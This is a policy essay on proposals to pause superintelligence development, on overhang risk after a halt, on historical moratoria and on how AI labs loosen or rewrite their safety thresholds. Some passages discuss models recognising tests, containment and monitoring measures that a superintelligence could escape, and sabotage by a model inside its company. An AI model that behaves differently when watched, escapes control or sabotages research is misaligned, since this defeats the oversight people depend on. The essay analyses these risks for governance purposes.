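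Both conditions require whoever wants to build to persuade others first, and the prohibition continues if scientists or the public remain divided. The statement doesn't define what share of scientists makes a broad consensus, or which country's public has to agree. One condition can also be met without the other. Voters might reject a system that would take their jobs even if scientists consider it safe, or welcome one that scientists still fear.

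Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected to the exit rule more than to the prohibition. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him as saying he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". The "until proven safe" part concerned him because he didn't see how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was surprised because he had assumed the exit was a compromise to win over people like Ball.

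Ball raises a real difficulty, because much of the evidence that a superintelligence would be safe would have to come from systems somewhat like it, and a broad reading of the prohibition could rule those out. Zvi, who signed, reads it narrowly, as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He also doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right if developers can meet that requirement, but otherwise the prohibition is permanent in practice.

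### Why misalignment is harder than weapons misuse

For weapons misuse, people can at least write a test that resembles the danger. An exit rule could require any model above a stated level of ability to have filters and other safeguards that withstand such a test.

Finke describes a test in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. If full successes happen at random at a constant rate, this result gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 / 3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. A model that faces a million hours of attacks after release could therefore still fail up to 1,000 times. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten questions within five days. An exit condition based on this test needs many more hours of testing, but failures are easy to recognize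 and more testing gives a better estimate of how often they occur.

There is no agreed test of this kind for misalignment. The evidence comes from the model's own behavior, and the model may have recognized that it was being tested. The failure that matters most might happen only once the model has enough power to succeed, and nobody can safely give it that power to find out. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of future behavior for a model than for a filter.

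Alternatively, an exit rule could require a complete and understandable list of the "features", or distinct concepts, in a model's computation. Finke discusses a line of interpretability research that tries to produce such a list and use it to explain the model's outputs, but researchers haven't agreed on a precise version of this requirement. Another research program aims to prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements. Such a proof would be an excellent exit condition, but many developers seem to think it is out of reach, and if they are right, the condition would never be met.

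A more modest rule would treat the model as possibly hostile and depend on whether it could do any damage. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a joint US–China slowdown, takes this approach. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies would monitor everything the model did, and people would keep trying to break the security. A regulator could test most of this. But the plan relies on these measures only for models up to about the level of the best human experts, since a superintelligence could probably find a way out. An exit rule for misalignment may therefore be possible for the next step in capability long before one is possible for all later steps.

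### How MIRI's agreement would end

MIRI's proposed international agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Before the restrictions are lifted, Scher and colleagues would want to see a strong field of alignment research that has been solving alignment problems for several years. They would also want a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, so these conditions are closer to a list of topics for an exit rule than to a finished rule.

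Under the agreement, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a technical body could update the compute thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could veto these decisions, and fundamental changes would need its consensus. If the evidence stayed inconclusive, either country could keep the limits unchanged. Scher and colleagues also provide for a review conference every three years.

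Under MIRI's terms, a country could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, a phrase from older arms treaties, but only with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face sanctions, or even military action, if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months' notice, because somebody has already built a frontier data center in about that time and members would need to respond if an outsider did the same. A shorter notice period makes it easier for countries to sign, but MIRI's terms make it much harder for a country to leave and start racing.

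Critics say MIRI's agreement lacks an exit plan. It has a body that can change the rules, but the agreement may not last long enough for anyone to satisfy the exit conditions. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk stayed constant, only a quarter of such agreements would survive intact for 20 years, and an eighth for 30. The estimate is a guess, but Plan A aims for an exit within a decade or two because of this risk.

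### What builds up during a halt

Larsen and colleagues worried that unused training methods would accumulate under a cap on prediction loss. During a full halt, chips can keep improving too, so when the halt ends, developers could have several years of improvements in both chips and training methods to use at once.

As a rough illustration, if governments stopped frontier training for five years, a dollar would buy 2² = 4 times as much computing power by the end, based on a historical trend quoted by PauseAI in which this amount doubles every 2.5 years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, they would add a factor of 3⁵ = 243. A company with its old budget could then train a model with 4 × 243 = 972 times as much effective compute. Effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so the first new run would bring ln 972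 / ln 9, or about 3.1, years of normal progress.

| What continues during the five years | Increase in effective compute at restart | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 4-fold | 8 months |
| Better chips, and algorithms at half the usual pace | 62-fold | 1.9 years |
| Better chips, and algorithms at the usual pace | 972-fold | 3.1 years |

(Half the usual pace means that algorithms take two years to become three times as efficient.)

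The company would still be behind where it would have been without the halt, but it would cover three years of progress in one step. The jump would be smaller if the halt limited only raw computing power, because developers could use better algorithms in permitted runs as they found them. But such a halt would also hold back less progress in the meantime.

Plan A carries a larger version of this risk because it deliberately lets countries keep building chips, so that developers can choose safer but less efficient methods. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the agreement collapsed. By 2033, three years after the pause on software progress began, total computing power would be about 100 times as large. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would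 make it about 25 times as fast, shortening a year-long explosion to about two weeks. By 2040 it could take less than a day.

#### Restarting in steps

The obvious remedy is to lift the limit gradually. In the five-year example, regulators could let effective compute triple, spend six months testing the new models, and allow another tripling only if the tests went well. Two triplings a year are a ninefold increase, the same as in Anthropic's normal year, so developers would take about three years to use up what had accumulated. Finke also envisions a series of increases. Plan A has the United States and China raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same time and the same rate. The two countries would pause again at about the level of top human geniuses and use those models to work on alignment for around ten years. Pachocki's rising limits on prediction loss are similar.

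Resuming in steps helps when the restart is planned, but not when a pause collapses suddenly and nobody is left to enforce the steps. One way to prepare for a collapse is to limit how much computing power and algorithmic progress build up during the pause. PauseAI would restrict relevant hardware research as well as training, but would approve particular training runs that developers can show are safe, so that safety researchers aren't left studying old models. Forethought leans toward stopping the growth of computing power at first and letting algorithms improve slowly, because countries would be much more willing to add chips later than to destroy chips they already have. It isn't sure this is safer overall, because better algorithms can leak to secret projects and more efficient models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read.

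Plan A would deter violations by making each country's chips easy for the other to destroy. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that a country would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to destroy America's data centers knowing that it would lose its own, along with factories and robots that by then made up most of the economy. Fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, would also keep both sides from destroying the data centers.

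#### The case that the jump would be small

AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one that came close, in the land speed record. The record stopped improving in 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Jet engines developed in the meantime, mainly for military aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend.

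AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input when a major customer stops buying it. It concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at about its previous rate or slower. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* is less definite and puts the outcome somewhere between resuming at the previous rate and catching up completely.

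The historical search is useful evidence that a jump is not inevitable, but few technologies have gone through an outside halt while their main input kept improving, so the hundreds of graphs include far fewer relevant cases. The explanations also fit a long, complete ban better than the halts now under discussion. If companies can keep selling access to existing models, they will continue to buy chips and keep most of their researchers. A six-month halt would give people little time to leave, but improvements would also have little time to accumulate.

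### Three earlier moratoria

#### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. The committee said from the start that the moratorium would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to keep the new organisms from spreading.

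About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safeguards. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and a few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these safeguards into formal guidelines in 1976. Regulators relaxed many of the rules as experience accumulated, though AI Impacts notes that regulation is still stricter than before the moratorium.

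This case is the most encouraging of the three and the most like a conditional pause with named safeguards. But the field was small, mostly academic and not yet making money, so researchers lost little by waiting. They could also test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory without worrying, as they might with an AI model, that it was changing its behavior to pass the test.

#### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

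On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The exit condition was for officials to commission a study of the risks and benefits, consult scientists and adopt a new policy. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let about ten of them go ahead.

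The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the expected benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question. The pause could end while scientists still disagreed about whether the research was worth doing, because proposals could now be judged individually. The White House ordered another pause in May 2025.

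The government could enforce this halt by withholding money, which would have little effect on AI companies that raise their own. The halt also didn't bind private or foreign laboratories that worked without American funds. Each project needed a separate decision, whereas one frontier model can be used for thousands of purposes as soon as it exists.

#### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a test ban, as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. He also offered to extend the halt a year at a time if the countries set up a working inspection system and made progress on disarmament. The talks began on 31 October, and Britain joined the halt. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped.

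The three countries never agreed on inspections. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing with advance notice, but it did not do so. The informal halt lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it had evidently prepared during the halt. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

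The burst of testing resembles the restart people fear in AI, although a large number of tests does not necessarily mean a jump in what the weapons can do. The nuclear halt was easier to maintain in one respect, because distant instruments could detect a large atmospheric explosion. A training run produces no such signal, and a company could use the result in secret. Even with remote detection, negotiators couldn't agree on how to verify small underground tests, and the 1963 treaty did not ban them.

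## How thresholds are rewritten as they come near

A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a threshold can change without warning to outsiders.

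Critics call it goalpost shifting when a company weakens or reinterprets a threshold as its models approach it. The company can raise the threshold, narrow what counts as reaching it, weaken the required safeguards, or leave the next level undefined. Anthropic's policy offers the most detailed public record, because it has gone through nine versions since 2023 and includes a changelog.

### Raising the threshold

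Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. For a model at the lower level, Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

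Version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower level on 24 February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic had judged, with difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it. The only remaining threshold for AI research was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously interpreted the higher level this way.

A model that could replace a junior researcher might fall well short of doubling the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates that doubling it would require AI to make researchers' labor roughly four to nine times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power.

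Anthropic removed a threshold just when it was struggling to show that its models were below it, and in doing so also dropped its promise to write the affirmative case. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 did include some of what an affirmative case would cover, and version 3.0 added a separate threshold for sabotage. Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic split the original threshold in 2025 in order to drop half of it later.

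Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. The second version turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which required only more testing and faster preparation of the safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It also said it no longer thought these abilities called for the stronger safeguards.

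### Narrowing what counts

Anthropic rewrote the remaining AI research threshold twice within five months.

| Version | How fast progress must be | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), February | A model could fit two years of 2018–24 progress into one | No further condition |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), April | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | The trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration |
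| Version 3.4, July | Twice that rate, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help | The trend "seems likely to lead" to even greater acceleration |

(The April version also added full replacement of Anthropic's research staff as another way to meet the threshold.)

Suppose a company's fastest progress without AI's help was 10 points a year on some index of ability. It now progresses 12 points a year, but would have slowed to 6 without AI. Its current pace is twice what it would be without AI, which meets the April condition on speed, but only 1.2 times its previous best, which does not meet the July condition.

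Anthropic gave this kind of case as its reason for the change. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might stay steady, whereas the company wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That aim is reasonable, but even if progress were steady, people might want to know that a company in this position depends heavily on AI for its research.

The new comparison also depends on which years count as free of significant help from AI. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speedup in 2025, although it thought its models had been key to sustaining it. If part of 2025 counts as free of significant help, the rate that Anthropic has to double is higher than the 2018–24 rate in the February version. The stricter wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR thought might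 have crossed the threshold.

The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons became narrower in one way and wider in another. Until May 2026, it covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now covers AI that can replace the scarce experts such teams would otherwise have to recruit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring others. For example, a model might significantly help a team that already has a leading specialist, letting it finish a weapon in six months instead of three years, without replacing anyone.

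But the earlier wording covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording also covers weapons that could do comparable damage. Anthropic's September finding that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the rare experts therefore applies to a wider range of weapons, but it doesn't show whether the model could significantly help a team that has such an expert.

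### Weakening the required safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, amended a footnote to the security standard for the third AI Safety Level, ASL-3. The standard specifies whom Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. It already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days after the amendment took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

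Anthropic argued that the change hardly affected the risk. The weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have unguarded access to a model, which they were more likely to get through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. For AI research, the main concern was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

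The argument about sabotage is sound, but the one about weapons has a gap. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone access without safeguards. Such a theft may be very unlikely, but the small number of possible thieves is little evidence of how much harm one of them could do.

The February 2026 rewrite had a larger effect on future security. Anthropic had planned to protect its more capable models against theft by states, a standard that corresponds to Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND. The rewrite turned this standard into a recommendation for the whole industry and removed the general commitment to pause.

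#### Adjusting to competitors

A company can also reserve the right to weaken its safeguards later, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. If another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

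These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly copying a careless rival, but if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could have fairly weak ones and still be more protective. Each company can also be right that it adds little risk while several companies together add a lot. Suppose a careless developer creates a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe per year, and each company that responds by relaxing its safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Five such companies would raise the yearly risk from 2 to 3 percent.

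Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any frontier developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the clause, which would also have required Anthropic to acknowledge the risk from its own models and press the US government to act. The 2026 rewrite replaced strong future safeguards, which Anthropic might lower if competitors did not match them, with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

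Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, when it described the safeguards in its revised framework as recommendations for the industry as a whole. It argued that one company's precautions do little for society if others don't take them. The three companies therefore came to treat their competitors' behavior as a reason to require less of themselves than they otherwise might.

### Leaving the next level undefined

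In 2023, Anthropic left its higher safety levels undefined but promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It withdrew this promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it put Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so a separate set of tests for each level would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

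The same update described further thresholds for weapons and AI research, but the safeguards were less clear. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined its fourth-level standards, and that version 3.0 stopped referring to them. Anthropic now thinks that a list of controls for future models is too rigid, and that it is better to specify what a developer must argue. This lets a company use better methods when they become available, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company is behind schedule, because they have no list to compare its progress with.

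A company can go further and remove a whole category. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four areas of risk, and under it OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High for persuasion after mitigation. OpenAI had rated several models Medium for persuasion before it dropped the category in April 2025. It said the framework should focus on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its models for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

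OpenAI had not announced that any model was High, so this is weaker evidence that developers change thresholds as models approach them than the removal of AI R&D-4. But under the new framework, no level of persuasive ability would block a release. OpenAI also moved self-replication and nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research, which have no thresholds with required safeguards.

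Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy in February 2026, along with references to cyberattacks. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change in the policy, and suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to result in a catastrophe.

### Changes that tightened the rules

Many revisions added requirements. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

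OpenAI's 2025 framework gave AI self-improvement its own category and thresholds. Google DeepMind added recommended security levels for its thresholds in February 2025. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk much like persuasion, which OpenAI had stopped tracking five months earlier. The September revision also required a safety case review for large-scale internal use of models that reach Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research, whereas earlier reviews had focused on public release.

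The cuts affected the companies sooner than the additions did. Most of the new thresholds concerned abilities that models did not yet have, and many of the other additions were requirements to review or disclose something. The clearest cuts affected rules that Anthropic was about to meet or might soon break. The lower damage requirement for new weapons is a partial exception, since Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that threshold.

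### Learning or convenience

Critics see this pattern as evidence that developers change their commitments to suit their release schedules. One drawback Zvi sees in Anthropic's policy is that the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls short of the threshold. He thinks companies should honor a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a product will tend to rationalize.

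Anthropic's review of the policy's first year provides some support for this view. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and failed to design one set of tests to establish the required sixfold margin. The version of the policy it published at the same time relaxed the testing schedule and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic was poorly placed to judge whether these requirements were too strict, because it had just missed them.

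The companies reply that they wrote the early thresholds with very little evidence and have since learned a lot. This is true. In 2023, nobody had run such a policy or knew how well the tests would work. Anthropic thinks the late tests were better because its staff had more time to draw out the models' abilities. It also argues that fixed tests can miss new dangers and raise false alarms. On this view, a company that refused to change its policy would waste effort on minor risks and neglect more serious ones.

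Anthropic says it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, and it keeps the old wording of goals it has completed or significantly changed. In an update from around July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it doubted that isolated computer networks, one of its security goals, would be feasible within the next one or two years. It still planned to finish the first phase of the work to better judge whether they were. A company that simply no longer wanted to pursue the goal could have given the same explanation, so outsiders need evidence beyond the company's account of its motives.

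If companies honestly revise thresholds as they learn more, they should sometimes find that a threshold their models are approaching is too lax, and tighten it before a release. If they almost always find that it is too strict, convenience becomes the more likely explanation for the changes. This evidence is weaker when a company deliberately set its early thresholds low to be safe, as Anthropic did, because better knowledge should then allow it to raise some of them.

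### Four tests

Outsiders can ask four things about any change to a threshold:

- **Timing:** Did the company make the change before it knew the result the rule would apply to? A change made long beforehand can't be a response to that result.
- **Direction:** Did the change loosen or tighten the rule? A company gains little in the short run by tightening a rule that is about to apply to it.
- **Approval:** Who agreed to it? Approval means more when it comes from people who don't benefit from the release.
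- **Reasons:** Did the company publish specific reasons that others can check?

The answers for two of Anthropic's changes are similar on paper.

| Test | Security standard, May 2025 | AI research threshold, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard | While the evidence was accumulating, four months before Anthropic said it had met the threshold |
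| Direction | Loosened | Mostly loosened |
| Approval | Anthropic's board, under its normal procedure | Anthropic's board, under its normal procedure |
| Reasons | A short explanation in the changelog | An explanation in the changelog and a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) |

The security change looks more like a response to the schedule. By 14 May, Anthropic must have been well into preparing the protections for Claude Opus 4. It had written the standard seven months earlier and revised the policy only six weeks earlier, yet the reasons it gave in May did not depend on any new discovery about models. It may have learned from trying to build the protections that keeping out insiders was harder than expected, but that would be a lesson about how hard the safeguard was to build rather than about the danger. The change may still have made little difference to the risk, since the rest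 of the standard remained in force.

The July change to the AI research threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic had a clear conceptual reason for it, and in November it declared that it had met the threshold even under the stricter wording. A company that had rewritten the rule to avoid a declaration would probably have waited longer to make one, especially since Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected from future models. However, the declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything, so it had less reason to avoid making one. The change looks more like a good-faith correction, but someone with no stake in the result should have reviewed it.

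The timing test is hard for outsiders to apply because they know when a policy changed but usually not when the company first saw the relevant results, which may have been weeks before publication. Embedded evaluators could keep a dated record of those results.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to give an outside body control over the thresholds. A company could propose a change, but a regulator or standards organization would have to approve it. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Outside approval would delay changes. If it took six months, and the length of tasks models can do doubled every four months, models could handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the time the new wording took effect. The body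 would also need expertise found mostly inside the companies, and it might keep a bad threshold because nobody wanted the blame for relaxing it.

A notice period would leave the decision with the company but prevent last-minute changes. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks, but gives them up to 30 days after the change to do so. A stronger rule could require 90 days' notice before a company loosens a threshold or safeguard, while allowing it to tighten them immediately. Under that rule, the security change that Anthropic published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against more kinds of insiders or delay the release by 82 days. If Anthropic was right that the change hardly affected the risk, a delay would have made customers wait for very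 little extra safety.

A stricter rule would let companies tighten their thresholds but never relax them. It would be simple to enforce, since nobody would have to judge a company's reasons, but a mistakenly strict threshold would be permanent. Anthropic would still have to apply its stronger safeguards to every model that met its 2023 trigger for self-replication, even if the trigger turned out to be a poor sign of danger. Zvi wants companies to accept real sacrifices before they relax a rule, but he rejects an absolute ban on relaxing them because no company could then risk writing a strict one. A company that knew it could never relax its thresholds would set them as high as possible from the start.

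One compromise would let a company loosen a threshold only for models it has not begun to train. This would remove most of the incentive to rewrite the rule for a particular release, while still letting the company correct mistakes eventually. It would take longer to work for something like automated research, where the threshold applies to the company's overall progress and no single model marks the start. Companies and regulators might also disagree about whether further training of an existing model produces a new one.

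The easiest remedy is to report results under both the old and the new wording for perhaps a year. Under this approach, Anthropic would have continued after February 2026 to report whether each new model could replace an entry-level researcher, even though a positive answer no longer required an affirmative case. Everyone could then see whether a revision had changed the outcome. The company would have to maintain two sets of tests, and the old ones might take experts away from more useful work. It could still go ahead after reporting that a model had crossed the old threshold.

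## What companies did when thresholds were reached

Rewriting a threshold matters only if the company would have acted differently under the old wording. Five episodes between May 2025 and December 2026, all involving Anthropic or OpenAI, give some idea of what companies do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, or gets close enough that nobody can rule out that it has.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

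Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply the next AI Safety Level if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Every earlier Claude model had run under the second level, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. The third level's protections had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

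In one of Anthropic's tests, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model on 22 May with third-level protections, but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

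Anthropic announced no delay, partly because it had started early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections in anticipation of later models, although Claude Sonnet 3.7, its most recent model, did not require them. (It also loosened the security standard eight days before the release.)

Anthropic could take the precaution with little delay because the protections were ready. If they had been six months from completion, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back for six months on the same uncertain test results. Its staff would have had a much stronger incentive to conclude that the model was still some distance from the threshold.

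### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and connect to other services. The agent did about as well as earlier models on tests of dangerous abilities, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology and applied the required safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with that rating. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats,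 praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had proof.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations made them safe to deploy even without safeguards. But from July, its argument for safety in biology depended on the safeguards working.

The rating soon became routine. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating the models it offered to everyone on ChatGPT as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A month later it still called the biological rating of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests of laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on how well human experts do:

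| What the test covers | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that people usually pick up through practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result on the test of practical knowledge depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals. It counts them as successes because the model might be able to answer the questions it refuses. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. More than a year after the first High rating, the company was still applying the safeguards without having settled whether its models need them. This is a reasonable way to handle a threshold that requires only safeguards, but it would be much harder to sustain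 if the threshold required a halt.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had removed references to cyberattacks from its policy in February 2026, so it had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to reach. The model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic wrote that it decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. On 7 April it gave a small group of partners access to use the model for defense while the software industry prepared for attackers with similar tools.

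Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos Preview was skilled enough in areas such as cybersecurity and biology for people to misuse it in cyberattacks or to make weapons. Anthropic later developed its Fable models, which have safeguards against such misuse, to offer similar abilities more widely.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more severely than Claude Opus 4, even though no cyber threshold required it to. This is evidence that a company can hold back a model voluntarily. It also shows how easily a list of thresholds can omit the danger that turns out to be most urgent. The restriction limited who could use the model but did not stop Anthropic from developing more capable ones.

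### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI must also keep the risk sufficiently low during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no model at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

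OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The warning had come the night before, after a few days of internal tests. OpenAI had already paused some training before the announcement because of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
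|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work with it that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many other jobs involving Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold |
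| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

#### What the tests showed

One of OpenAI's benchmarks tests whether models can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest effort setting, but recalling flaws from its training data may have helped. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

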